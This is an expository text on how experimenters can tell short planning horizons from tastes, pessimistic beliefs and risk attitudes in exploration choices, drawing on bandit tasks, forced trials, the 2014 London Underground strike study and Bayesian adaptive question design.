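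Observing earns no points, so immediate reward can't explain why anyone keeps doing it. Suppose the player knows that one light comes on 70 per cent of the time, but not which one. After one observation, betting on the colour seen earns 0.16 points on average. A player who looks only one trial ahead therefore never observes a second time, and earns about 8 points over 50 trials. A player who keeps observing until one colour leads by four makes about nine observations and earns about 15 points.

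If the machine never changes, the player should do all the observing first and then only bet, because information is worth most when many bets remain and betting provides no evidence that could change the player's mind. Navarro and Newell tested 108 people, who each played five games of 50 trials with a 70:30 split. Some played with machines whose bias never changed, and others with machines whose bias sometimes switched, which they knew could happen. Both groups observed most in the first ten trials, but those with unchanging machines observed more at the start and less afterwards than those with changing ones, as they should.

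Even so, people with unchanging machines kept going back to check. Navarro and Newell found that people behaved as if they expected the machines to change more often than they did. They argue this is a fairly safe mistake. In one simulated game with an unchanging machine, a model built on the assumption of no change scored 29, while a model built to allow for change scored 21. When the machine did change, the first model scored −11 and the second 15.

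Attitudes to risk also affect the results, but in the opposite direction from an ordinary bandit task. *Bipolar disorders and creativity* notes that bets in a recent version are risky because they can lose points. Observing is safe, so someone who dislikes uncertain rewards may observe for longer, which looks like foresight. This dislike can't explain betting too early, so early betting is better evidence of a short horizon here than avoiding the untried option is in the chocolate task. A strong preference isn't a plausible explanation either, since a point is worth the same whichever colour wins it. But a player may bet early because they have a confident hunch about the machine. Asking them to estimate the odds before their first bet would help to rule this out.

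Some experiments remove rewards from the learning stage. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports one in which 194 people played up to 22 rounds of a card game. Each round had four tables with two decks on each, and the cards came in two colours. On every trial, players chose between two of the tables and turned over a card at the one they chose. A test began at an unpredictable point after at least ten trials. The experimenters named the winning colour, and players had to say which deck on each table had more of it. Each correct answer earned 25 cents, but turning over cards earned nothing.

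Players didn't know the winning colour while they were sampling, so no deck could look better or worse than another. This rules out both a strong preference and a pessimistic belief about an option's value. Patience also hardly affects which table a player should choose. In the delay formula, choosing the more informative table means giving up no immediate reward, so even an agent that gives the test very little weight should choose it. An agent that gives the test no weight has no reason to prefer either table. Good sampling in this task therefore doesn't show that an agent would give up a reward to learn something.

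People usually chose the table they knew less about. But on about a fifth of trials, when they knew very little about either table, they preferred the one they knew better. The switch came at a combined uncertainty of 1.28 nats (a nat is a unit of entropy). The maximum, when someone has no idea which deck is better on either table, is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39 nats, so people avoided uncertainty only when they knew almost nothing.

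The study suggests that people do this to save mental effort. They decided faster when they followed this pattern, and it didn't impair their learning. They also tended to return to the table they had chosen more recently, and those who did so more often tended to do better on the test. Repeating a choice can be part of a sensible way to learn with limited memory, even when the option has no value. Dislike of uncertainty may also not be a fixed trait, since the same person may seek out the unfamiliar option when the rest of the task is clear and avoid it when everything is new.

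Experimenters can use the same separation to study AI systems. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), people and language models sampled up to four buttons, which showed red or green, and then had to say which button was biased towards red. When the models reasoned step by step, they drew conclusions from the evidence more like people did, but they still chose what to sample differently. A preference for a familiar reward can't explain this difference, because the buttons offered only evidence for the final answer. The difference also doesn't show that the models were myopic, since they had no immediate reward to give up.

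## Forced trials: making the agent try the alternative

To find out whether an agent would like an option it keeps refusing, an experimenter can temporarily make the choice for it. On a *forced trial*, the experimenter or circumstances determine which option the agent takes. The instructed trials in the Horizon Task are an example, though their purpose is to control what participants know. After a forced trial, the agent chooses freely again, with experience of both options. Its original preference was informed if it returns to the known option after a fair trial, but not if it stays with the alternative.

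### What a switch leaves open

Three of the agents that refused the second option in the chocolate task are the patient one with c = 18, the one with c = 10 that looks one step ahead, and the patient but pessimistic one with c = 10. If a forced trial reveals champagne, all three switch, although only one has a short horizon. If it reveals nothing, all three go back to chocolate.

Switching therefore shows that the agent lacked some information, as most agents do about an option they have never tried, but it doesn't prove myopia.

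A smaller reward distinguishes the agents better. If the second option turns out to be worth 12, the agent with c = 18 returns to chocolate, while the pessimistic and short-sighted agents switch. To separate these two, the experimenter can return each one to chocolate, offer a new box from the same source, and see whether it tries the box unprompted. The pessimistic agent may try it, because it has learned that these boxes are better than it thought, but the trial has not made the short-sighted agent look further ahead.

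But one lucky box can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent correctly puts the probability of champagne at 0.3, but only as firmly as if it had opened two boxes. If it finds champagne in the next box, its estimate rises to (0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.53. At that probability, even the short-sighted agent will try another box, and so will the patient agent with c = 18.

The experimenter can avoid this by making the agent open ten boxes, three of which hold champagne. An agent with an accurate estimate of 0.3 will keep that estimate, however weakly it holds it. If the pessimistic agent holds its belief as firmly as if it had already opened ten boxes, its estimate rises from 0.05 to (0.5 + 3)/20 = 0.175, well above the one in eleven at which trying becomes worthwhile over ten trials.

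| Agent | Second option turns out to be worth 20 | Second option turns out to be worth 12 | Fresh box, after opening ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, c = 18 | Switches | Returns to chocolate | Refuses |
| Looks one step ahead, c = 10 | Switches | Switches | Refuses |
| Patient but pessimistic, c = 10 | Switches | Switches | Tries it |

An agent that switches for a reward of 12 but refuses the fresh box probably has a short horizon. A patient agent with accurate beliefs and c below 12 would expect to gain more than 15 by trying the box, so only a very strong dislike of uncertainty could explain its refusal.

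A trial also has to be long enough to be fair. In the earlier tool example, a sound tool fails on half of its jobs, so an agent that has to use it only once may see it fail and go back to the familiar tool. Over five forced jobs, a sound tool has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Switching costs cause the opposite problem, because the forced trial leaves the agent on the second option. Suppose an agent with c = 10 loses 15 each time it changes option. If the second option is worth 9 and nine trials remain, the agent would gain 1 per trial by going back, or 9 in total, but lose 15, so it stays with the option it likes less. The experimenter can prevent this by returning the agent to the known option before it chooses, or by removing the switching cost.

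### The London Underground strike

Circumstances sometimes force many people to experiment at once. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the strike. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to check whether commuters returned to their old routes afterwards.

The records run from 19 January to 15 February and show where and when each journey began and ended. The study followed 18,113 cards whose holders travelled between 7 and 10 a.m. on every working day without a strike and on at least one strike day. It defined each commuter's usual journey as the one between the stations they had used most often before the strike.

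Part of the network stayed open during the strike, so the researchers could compare commuters who had to experiment with those who did not. Their preferred comparison defined the first group as commuters who departed from their usual journey during the strike. After the strike, these commuters were 6.8 percentage points less likely to make their usual journey than before. For everyone else, the probability fell by 1.1 points, so the difference between the groups was 5.7 points.

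The researchers also looked at 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. They counted commuters as having switched if they made a different journey on 14 February, a week after normal service resumed. Some people would have changed routes anyway, so the relevant figure is the difference in switching between those who had to experiment and those who didn't, which depends on how the two groups are defined.

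| Who counts as having had to experiment | Extra switching, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Commuters who departed from their usual journey during the strike | 5.4 |
| Commuters whose usual entry or exit station closed | 2.6 |
| Commuters whose journey time changed by a factor of at least 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Commuters whose journey time changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Commuters whose journey time changed by a factor of at least 2 | 2.8 |

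The University of Cambridge announced that about one in 20 commuters kept their new route, which matches the highest of these estimates. Larcom and colleagues prefer that estimate because the other definitions leave many rerouted people in the comparison group. For example, someone whose connecting station closed had to find another route even if their first and last stations stayed open.

But the preferred definition also has a weakness, because it lets commuters sort themselves into groups, and those who kept to their usual journey through a strike may be the people most attached to it. Station closures are less open to this objection. Commuters whose entry station closed later used that station less, but their choice of exit station did not clearly change. Those whose exit station closed later used that station less, with no clear change in where they entered. A general readiness to change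 routes would not produce this pattern, so the strike itself probably changed the journeys of some commuters, though perhaps fewer than one in 20.

The commuters who went back may not have had an informed preference. They had tried an alternative for only a day or two, on crowded trains running a reduced service, and may not have found the best alternative available. For this reason, Larcom and colleagues argue that voluntary experiments on ordinary days would have led more people to switch.

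### Why had they not tried it before?

The alternative routes existed before the strike, so commuters could have found them without it. Larcom and colleagues consider two explanations for why they hadn't. Commuters may have searched sensibly and stopped because further searching wasn't worth the effort, or they may have been *satisficing*, settling for the first option that was good enough, and so searched less than they should have.

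To decide between these, they use a rule for optimal search from Weitzman (1979). If the current option is worth z and an untried one is worth an unknown amount x, trying it pays when

cost of trying < expected value of max(x − z, 0).

In other words, an alternative that turns out to be worse counts as zero, because the commuter can go back.

Commuters who had to experiment cut their travel time by about 20 seconds per journey relative to the others, or 40 seconds a day. Larcom and colleagues assume that this saving lasts four years, discount it at 4 per cent a year, and convert it to money using a study of how commuting affects life satisfaction, which gives £380. If commuters had been searching optimally, trying the best untried route for one day would have had to cost them more than £380, which the researchers find implausible.

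The £380 is a rough figure. Forty seconds a day adds up to about 11.5 hours over four years, so £380 works out at more than £30 per hour of commuting. The calculation uses an average net income of £26,176. The working paper labels this income monthly, but £380 follows only if it is annual. Someone on that income takes home about £13 an hour. Valuing commuting time at that rate lowers the threshold to about £150, which is still far more than a day on an unfamiliar route is likely to cost.

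Ordinary impatience doesn't explain the behaviour either. Larcom and colleagues calculate that the threshold would still be about £100 if commuters discounted the future at 80 per cent a year. It would be about £270 if they applied an extra 30 per cent discount to everything after today, a common way to model temptation.

The saving from a better route is worth a little under 40 pence per working day, so a trial that costs £3 pays for itself in about eight working days. A commuter would refuse the trial only if they looked less than eight working days ahead, discounted the future at about 11 per cent per working day, or believed the average gain was less than a hundredth of its true size. None of these seems likely to be the whole explanation. Many commuters may never have asked themselves whether there was a better route.

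Larcom and colleagues found evidence of mistaken beliefs. The Underground map is a diagram, and an earlier study found a correlation of only 0.22 between distances on the map and real distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to travel between them by train. For each station, the researchers measured how badly the map represents distances to other stations within two kilometres. Commuters who had to experiment were generally less likely to return to their old journey if they lived in or travelled to an area that the map distorts badly.

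That finding is less consistent than the main one. The twelve estimates use different definitions and treat entry and exit stations separately. Six are clearly in the expected direction, and three point slightly the other way. A distorted map also doesn't fully excuse commuters for not experimenting, because a far-sighted commuter who knew the map was unreliable would have had more reason to experiment.

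Larcom and colleagues also respond to the objection that the strike merely replaced one habit with another. They argue that two days are too short to form a habit, and that many commuters kept comparing routes after the strike before settling on one. One commuter who had always set out from Sydenham for Canary Wharf tried starting at Elverson Road during the strike. This person then alternated between the two for a while, which someone acting out of habit would not have done, and eventually settled on the new route.

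The study concludes that commuters gained more time from the strike than they lost. Rerouted commuters lost about 4.5 minutes per journey on strike days, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. At a saving of 40 seconds a day, they would recover this in 27 working days. However, the records cover only six working days after the strike, so the conclusion depends on the savings lasting. It also leaves out people who stayed at home or travelled some other way on both strike days.

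The average saving is hard to reconcile with the number of people who switched. If only one commuter in 20 found a better route, an average saving of 20 seconds means that each of them saved more than six minutes on a journey that takes 32 minutes on average. Either a few people had been using very poor routes, or more than one in 20 made smaller gains.

The published version of the study, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), concludes more cautiously that search costs *alone* are unlikely to explain the behaviour. A mixture of search costs, mistaken beliefs and short horizons could still explain it.

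### Discovering one's own tastes

Commuters can look up journey times, but nobody can look up whether they will like an unfamiliar food. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, model a person whose tastes never change but who can learn them only by consuming things. This person plans ahead, and tries an unattractive-looking good if

enjoyment given up now < δ × expected later benefit of knowing,

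where δ is the discount factor. The model predicts that people are less likely to discover a taste if they are impatient, averse to risk, poor or near the end of their lives. They are also less likely to discover it if the good is expensive, rare, available only in large amounts, or unappealing at first sight. An undiscovered taste is therefore weak evidence of a short horizon.

The model also suggests that beliefs about untried goods become too pessimistic over time, even if they start out unbiased. People try the goods they overestimate and discover their mistake, but they don't correct their underestimates because they avoid those goods.

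Delaney and colleagues tested this online with 646 people, who spent a budget on imaginary fruits for either 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always available and worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but the player saw only a guess, equally likely to be too high or too low, until buying one unit revealed the true value.

Players with more rounds tried more goods. By the end, 50 per cent of those with 20 rounds had tried everything, compared with 16 per cent of those with 10. The average error in players' beliefs across all the goods was close to zero at first, but by the last round it was −2.9 points in the 10-round game and −2.0 in the 20-round game. In each game, about a third of the players had tried every fruit that originally looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better.

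In one version of the game, guesses were off by up to 25 points. We can calculate that a player who treated these guesses as accurate and planned one round at a time would reject about half the fruits. The rejected fruits would have an average guessed value of 51 points but a true average of 62, and about 35 per cent of them would be better than bread. If an experimenter made this player try a rejected fruit, the player would have roughly a one in three chance of switching, even though the guesses were unbiased. Switching after a forced trial therefore doesn't show that someone is a pessimist by temperament.

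Some switches will also be mistakes. In the last round, when learning could no longer help them, about a third of the players still failed to choose the bundle they currently believed was best.

### Being made to try and choosing to try

A forced trial may affect an agent differently from a trial it chooses. Wang and colleagues tested this with four of their rats. In some games a light directed the rat to one of the two feeders for the first visit, and in others the rat chose. Each feeder's reward stayed the same throughout a game, so either kind of visit showed the rat how much that feeder gave.

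Nevertheless, after a directed visit, the rats were more likely to try the other feeder on their next choice, whatever reward they had just received. After a visit they had chosen themselves, they were less likely to switch straight away but switched more often later in the game. They also chose the better feeder more often overall. The researchers suggest that voluntary and guided learning may depend on different brain mechanisms, and mention a human study with a similar result.

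Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A rat that picks its own feeder probably goes to the one it already expects more from, so it has less reason to try the other, while a directed rat goes wherever the light is. The two kinds of game also took place in different weeks, and four rats are a small sample.

The result still matters for forced trials. If being directed to an option makes an agent more likely to leave it, the agent may return to the known option because it was forced to try the alternative, rather than because it judged the alternative worse. An experimenter can check for this by sometimes forcing the agent to take the *known* option. If the agent then leaves the known option more often than usual, the forcing is affecting its choices.

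### Letting a machine do the exploring

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a robot that never sees the rewards can turn a person's ordinary choices into forced trials. Each round, the person asks for an option, but the robot decides which one to play, and the person sees the result.

The paper proves that the robot can still guide the two of them to the best option if the person asks most often for whichever option has the best average result so far. The robot tries every option, but less and less often over time, and otherwise plays whatever the person has asked for most. It might explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 10 of the first 100 rounds but only 100 of the first 10,000. It tries each option often enough for the person to learn its value, while the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks towards zero.

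With this method, the robot doesn't need to know why the person never explored. A short-sighted person and a pessimistic one both end up with the option they like best. But the guarantee concerns the long-run average, and exploring can do harm when few rounds remain, as it would for the patient chocolate lover with c = 18 over ten trials. The method also fails if the person asks for things out of habit, because those requests don't reflect what the person has learned.

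Copying a person's requests is risky when the person is still learning. Suppose the person is a greedy learner and the robot always plays the person's most frequent request. If both settle on the same inferior option, neither will ever leave it, because the person sees no new evidence about the alternative and keeps requesting the option the robot already plays. If the person had known the rewards from the start and made only occasional slips, the same robot would have found the best option.

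A robot can easily help some people who choose badly on their own. Suppose someone repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss. If one option wins 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, this person picks the better option only three quarters of the time and wins 70 per cent of rounds. But each request shows whether the last round was a win, so the robot effectively sees every reward and can play as well as the best possible learner. Someone who asks for chocolate whatever happens gives the robot no information about the rewards.

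The researchers also trained robots in a version of the task where the robot either acts or lets the person choose. When the person was still learning the rewards, the robot first explored for them, then let them choose while it watched, and then kept playing the option they seemed to prefer. This is the same sequence as a forced-trial test. A robot trained with someone who already knew the rewards skipped the exploration.

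### Recommendation services

A recommendation service that promotes whatever a user has already clicked on resembles the robot that copies the most frequent request. A user who has never heard jazz doesn't ask for it, so the service doesn't suggest it.

A service can break this loop by showing unfamiliar items to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing their later choices with everyone else's. Larcom and colleagues suggest that journey-planning apps could encourage travellers to experiment. For two weeks, for example, an app could list an unfamiliar route first for a random half of its users. Because chance would decide who sees the new route, this test would avoid the main weakness of the researchers' preferred comparison in the strike study.

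The app should compare everyone who saw the suggestion, including people who ignored it, with everyone who did not, because people who follow an unfamiliar suggestion may already be more adventurous. Suppose 20 per cent of those who saw the suggestion followed it, nobody else tried the route, and later use was 1 percentage point higher among everyone who saw it than among those who did not. If the suggestion had no effect on people who ignored it, it raised later use among those who followed it by 1/0.20, or 5 percentage points.

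The service's own learning can distort the result. Once a user has played some jazz, an ordinary recommendation system will suggest more of it, so the user may keep listening because jazz is now at the top of the page. To measure a change in the user, the service has to give both groups the same suggestions after the trial period.

The length of the measurement also matters. Unfamiliar suggestions are worse on average than familiar ones while users are trying them, and the benefit comes later from the few that users keep. In the strike study, commuters needed 27 working days to recover the time they had lost, so an evaluation that ended after two weeks would have found a net loss. Judging exploration by its first two weeks is itself an example of a short horizon. But even if people use a service more in the long run, they don't necessarily benefit, since they can also spend more time on something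 they don't value.

### Does the trial change the taste?

A forced trial can reveal a taste that was there all along, but people can also come to like things through exposure. Larcom and colleagues recount that when a conflict with France cut off supplies of French wine in the early eighteenth century, British drinkers turned to port and came to love it. We can't tell from this whether they discovered an existing taste for port or acquired one by drinking it for years.

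The fruit experiment cannot help with this question because the software fixed each fruit's value in advance. The strike lasted only two days, so commuters probably did not develop new tastes, though some might have grown fond of a new walk.

An experimenter can try to tell learning from a change of taste by watching how liking changes over repeated trials. What an agent learns will sometimes disappoint it, so some forced trials should make it like the alternative less. If liking rises after almost every trial, even for options the agent had no reason to underestimate, exposure is probably changing its taste. Learning should also stop once there is nothing more to find out, whereas an acquired taste may keep growing with each exposure and fade after a long break.

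The most direct check is to force the agent to try an option it already knows well but rarely chooses. It has nothing to learn from these trials, so if it chooses the option more often afterwards, the trials have changed its taste or created a habit.

This makes it hard to decide how long a forced trial should be. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to an agent and the first glass of champagne is worth 8, but each glass makes the next one worth 1 more. After one forced glass, the next is worth 9, and an agent that doesn't foresee the change returns to chocolate. After five, the next is worth 13, and the agent stays with champagne. A longer trial is fairer when results are noisy, but it gives the agent's tastes more time to change. The experimenter could vary the length of the trial and see whether the agent's later choices keep shifting after it has had enough experience to judge the option.

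With some AI systems, the experimenter can run many copies of the same system from an identical starting state. One copy can have one forced trial, another five, and a third none, and no copy carries anything over to the next test. The experimenter can then measure how the number of forced trials affects a single agent, which was impossible with London's commuters.

If exposure changes the taste, "informed preference" becomes ambiguous. In the example, the agent was right to prefer chocolate to its first glass of champagne, and also right to prefer champagne five glasses later. If an assistant makes its user keep trying something until the user likes it, that does not show that the user's original choice was a mistake.

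## Choosing the questions that discriminate best

Forced trials take up an agent's time and may change its tastes. Describing a task and asking the agent what it would do, or offering it a single real choice, is often quicker. But many such questions are useless, because agents with different reasons for staying with chocolate would give the same answer. *Bayesian experimental design* is a way to work out in advance which questions are likely to tell these agents apart.

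### What a question is worth

*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1956 how to compare experiments by the information they are expected to provide. To apply this idea to the chocolate task, an experimenter needs a *prior* and a *likelihood*. The prior gives a probability to each combination of the unknown quantities, such as the value of chocolate c and the discount factor γ. The likelihood is the probability that an agent with particular values of c and γ would give each possible answer to a question. For an agent that never makes mistakes, the threshold rule from the chocolate task gives the likelihood.

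If θ stands for the unknown quantities, q for the question and y for the answer, the *expected information gain* is

EIG(q) = Σ P(θ) P(y | θ, q) log₂ [P(y | θ, q) / P(y | q)],

where the sum runs over every θ and every y, and P(y | q) is the probability of the answer averaged over the prior. The result is in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

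The formula also equals the experimenter's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew θ. A good question therefore has an answer that the experimenter can't predict but someone who knew θ could. If every agent would answer by tossing a coin, the experimenter can't predict the answer but also learns nothing about θ from it.

After each answer, the experimenter multiplies the probability of each θ by the likelihood of the answer under that θ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and recalculates the gains to pick the next question. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) describes expected information gain as the dominant criterion for choosing questions this way in the behavioural sciences.

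### Six questions for three agents

Suppose the experimenter knows that an agent is one of two kinds, each equally likely. Agent A has c = 18 and is patient. Agent B has c = 10 and looks one step ahead. Both give the prize a probability of 0.3. The experimenter can change the prize and the number of trials, then ask whether the agent would try the second option.

A third possible agent, C, is patient and has c = 10 but gives the prize a probability of only 0.05. The last column below assumes all three agents are equally likely.

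| Question | A | B | C | Bits, if A or B | Bits, if A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 20, 10 trials | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Prize 20, 1 trial | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Prize 40, 10 trials | Tries | Tries | Tries | 0 | 0 |
| Prize 40, 1 trial | Refuses | Tries | Refuses | 1 | 0.92 |
| Prize 20, 30 trials | Tries | Refuses | Tries | 1 | 0.92 |
| Prize 20, 10 trials, odds stated as 0.3 | Refuses | Refuses | Tries | 0 | 0.92 |

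Doubling the prize or cutting the task to one trial won't separate the agents if the experimenter starts from the wrong design. A prize of 40 over ten trials tempts everyone, while a prize of 20 on a single trial tempts nobody. With a single trial and a prize of 40, planning doesn't matter, and the second option has an expected value of 12, which is more than chocolate is worth to B but less than it is worth to A. Thirty trials with a prize of 20 also separate A and B, but through their planning, because only the patient agent's threshold rises with the number of trials.

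Neither of those questions separates A from C, but stating the odds does, because it corrects C's belief and tells A and B nothing new. Telling all three agents apart takes 1.58 bits, more than any yes-or-no answer can provide, so the experimenter needs at least two questions. The experimenter can always identify the agent by offering a prize of 40 on one trial and then, if the agent refuses, stating the odds for the original task.

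The order of the questions matters if the agent remembers earlier ones. Once C hears and believes that the odds are 0.3, it behaves like any other patient agent with c = 10, and later questions can't reveal that it was ever pessimistic. Questions that don't change the agent's beliefs should come first, unless the experimenter can put each question to a fresh copy.

Real agents also make mistakes, and then the two one-bit questions are no longer equally informative. Suppose the log odds that an agent tries the second option are half the total gain it expects from trying. With one trial and a prize of 40, A expects to lose 6, but B expects to gain only 2 and so refuses 27 per cent of the time. This question now yields 0.41 bits. With 30 trials and a prize of 20, A expects to gain 5.4 and B expects to lose 4, so that question yields 0.56 bits. The experimenter can improve both questions. Raising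 the single-trial prize to 47 puts its expected value midway between A's c and B's c, which increases the yield to 0.47 bits. Lengthening the other task to 100 trials increases its yield to 0.73 bits.

A question with a numerical answer can distinguish more agents. For example, one could ask at what charge on each chocolate the agent would try the second option. In the ten-trial task with a prize of 20, the answer is 1.8 for A and 4 for B, as before, and 3.1 for C, so one question identifies all three. This works only because the prior contains just these three agents. An agent with c = 7.8 that looks one step ahead would also answer 1.8. When c could be anything, a single answer separates taste from foresight no better than the record of past choices did.

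### Measuring everything or settling one point

An experimenter who wants to know only whether an agent is short-sighted still has to allow for uncertainty about its tastes. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call a quantity like c a nuisance parameter, meaning one that the model needs but the experimenter isn't trying to measure. The formula still works if θ stands for the explanation alone and the likelihood of each answer is an average over the tastes that explanation allows.

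In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung used this version to compare three mathematical curves for how quickly people forget a list of words. In each of four experiments, five people took part one after another. An algorithm chose three delays for each person, between 1 and 40 seconds, before they recalled the words, favouring delays at which the curves' predictions clearly differed. Two experiments strongly supported a power curve, with final probabilities of 0.89 and over 0.99. In the other two, no curve's probability exceeded 0.53. People varied widely in how many words they remembered, and choosing the delays well could not remove that variation.

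Averaging over tastes can also make the most useful first question look worthless. Suppose c is either 5 or 18 and the agent either is patient or looks one step ahead, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent knows the odds are 0.3, and no task can last more than ten trials. The experimenter has time for two questions and wants to learn only about the horizon.

| First question | Who tries | Bits about the horizon | Bits about everything |
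|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 30, 1 trial | Both agents with c = 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Prize 15, 10 trials | Only the patient agent with c = 5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Prize 25, 10 trials | All except the one-step agent with c = 18 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

Someone who always asks the question with the highest immediate gain about the horizon will start with one of the ten-trial questions and, after the best available second question, will have learned half a bit on average. It is better to start with the one-trial question, which reveals c but nothing about the horizon, because the second question can then be chosen to determine the horizon. If c is 5, a prize of 15 over ten trials separates the patient agent from the short-sighted one, and if c is 18, a prize of 25 does.

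Like the one-step agent in the chocolate task, the first experimenter mistakenly treats each question as though it were the last. Researchers call this approach greedy or myopic, according to *PASOA* (2024), a paper on sequential design. Rainforth and colleagues describe an alternative that trains a neural network to choose questions for their total gain over the sequence. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) takes the same approach.

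Choosing the question that teaches the most overall, as measured in the last column, is not a safe rule either. It picks the right first question in this example, the one-trial question. But if c could take any of 64 values, the experimenter could ask six one-trial questions, each gaining a full bit by halving the possibilities for c, without learning anything about the horizon.

### Questions about money now and money later

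Researchers have mostly used adaptive questions to measure how steeply people discount money. The older method is a fixed list of questions. For example, Sadeghiyeh and colleagues gave their students 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount A received after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, and a larger k means steeper discounting.

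Each item has an *indifference point*, the value of k at which the two sums are equally attractive. For a choice between $55 today and $75 in 61 days, it is

k = (75/55 − 1)/61 = 0.006.

Someone who takes the $55 must have a larger k. For $15 today or $35 in 13 days, the indifference point is 0.103, so someone who waits for the $35 must have a smaller k. A person who gives both answers has a k between the two. This range is wide, because money loses half its value after 168 days at one end and after fewer than 10 days at the other.

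With a fixed list, this person then answers several questions whose answers are already predictable. An adaptive questioner would instead choose an item near the middle of the range, such as $50 today or $100 in 40 days, which has an indifference point of 0.025.

A simple rule can choose discriminating questions without calculating how much information each would give. *Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress* used a task with six choices, starting with one between half a sum now and the whole sum later. The delay became longer after a patient answer and shorter after an impatient one. Six answers were enough to estimate the delay at which the money lost half its value, with possible estimates ranging from about 26 seconds to 52 years. In such a short search, however, one careless early answer can send the remaining questions to the wrong part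 of the range.

*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) compared a rule of this kind with questions chosen for their expected information. In the first experiment, 58 students visited twice, about a month apart, and completed two sessions with each method on each visit. Every session had 42 hypothetical choices. The rule-based method, called a staircase, adjusted the immediate sum after each answer.

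On the first visit, agreement between the two adaptive sessions passed 0.9 (where 1 is perfect) after 7 questions, while the staircase had not reached 0.9 after all 42. The adaptive questions also separated impatience from inconsistency better. Students' estimated discount rates correlated with how erratically they chose at 0.47 or more with the staircase, but never above 0.25 with the adaptive questions. An experimenter using the staircase could therefore more easily mistake a careless student for an impatient one.

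The method also worked outside the laboratory. Among 808 online workers who answered 20 questions per session, agreement reached 0.965, although each person's estimate was about three times less precise than the students'. Agreement between the students' two visits was lower, around 0.8, perhaps because people's impatience changes over a month.

Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, tested how well people's answers to adaptive questions predict their other choices. Their method picks the question likely to make the probability distribution over a person's parameters most sharply peaked, a criterion closely related to expected information gain. They gave 150 people 20 adaptive questions and another 146 people 75 choices arranged in 15 lists. Beforehand, everyone had stated the sums that would make them indifferent between earlier and later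 payments in eight other cases. The two methods predicted those sums equally well, but the adaptive one took significantly less time.

The two methods still gave different estimates of how patient people were. The average discount rate corresponded to a monthly discount factor of 0.81 with the adaptive questions and 0.90 with the lists. A payment delayed by a year would keep about 8 per cent of its value at the first rate and 26 per cent at the second, not counting a separate penalty that the model applies to any delay. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a good estimate of the horizon. In both groups, people with a larger penalty for any delay also tended to have a steeper discount rate, and in the model a larger value of one can partly make up for a smaller value of the other.

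Simulations avoid this difficulty because the researchers know the true values. In *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, adaptive questions about risk and time produced estimates about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

In questions about dated sums of money, unlike in the chocolate task, the respondent knows exactly what each option contains, so a low opinion of an untried option can't explain an impatient answer. Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive still could. But the answers may be a poor guide to the agent's horizon in other tasks. *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment* compared hypothetical money questions with a task in which people waited some seconds to see more of a partly hidden photograph, and found that people's discounting in one was unrelated to their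 discounting in the other. An experimenter who wants to know why someone never tries a new tool should therefore ask questions about tools.

### Separating patience from the value of the reward

Even a precise answer about money doesn't reveal a discount factor unless the experimenter knows how much more the larger sum is worth to the person. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* notes that researchers often assume utility is linear, meaning that twice the money is worth twice as much. Toubia and colleagues made this assumption in their comparison.

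Suppose someone finds $50 now and $100 in a year equally attractive. If their utility is linear, their discount factor is 0.5 per year. If their utility is the square root of the amount, their discount factor is √50/√100, or about 0.71. Assuming linear utility can therefore make someone who gets little extra enjoyment from the second $50 look more impatient than they are.

A question about risk can help separate these possibilities. The experimenter asks what sure sum would be as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The answer is $50 in the linear case and $25 in the square-root case. Andersen and colleagues (2008) combined the two kinds of question in a study of Danish adults, and estimated much lower discount rates than they would have by assuming linear utility. The correction assumes that the same utility function governs choices about risk and time. If someone turns down gambles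 because they dislike uncertainty itself, the experimenter will overestimate how quickly extra money loses its appeal for them, and so overestimate their patience.

Attema and colleagues (2016) measure discounting without measuring utility by keeping the reward the same and varying only when the person receives it. Suppose someone is indifferent between an extra $10 a week for the next four weeks and an extra $10 a week for the six weeks after that. Whatever an extra $10 is worth to them, the discount weights for the first four weeks must have the same sum as those for the next six. If the person discounts by a constant factor, that factor is about 0.92 per week. The method assumes only that, before discounting, the extra $10 is worth the same in every week.

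An experimenter studying repeated choices usually wants to know both the option's value and the discount factor. Market researchers also need to separate the two for durable goods, because a person who hasn't bought a Blu-ray player may not want one or may be waiting for the price to fall. One survey design deals with this by telling people the current and future prices, then asking when they would buy.

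A simplified version shows why this works. Let v be the value of a year's use, P₀ the price today and P₁ the price next year, and suppose that the person will buy in one year or the other. Buying now brings an extra year of use and means paying P₀ now instead of P₁ a year later. The person should buy now if

P₀ < v + γP₁.

Suppose the person will pay up to $104 today when next year's price is $80, and up to $122 when it is $100. The future price has risen by $20 and the cut-off by $18, so γ is 0.9. The value of a year's use is then 104 − 0.9 × 80, or $32. A completely myopic person would give the same cut-off both times. The announced price, like the temporary risk of losing a tool in Schneider's method, changes only the future.

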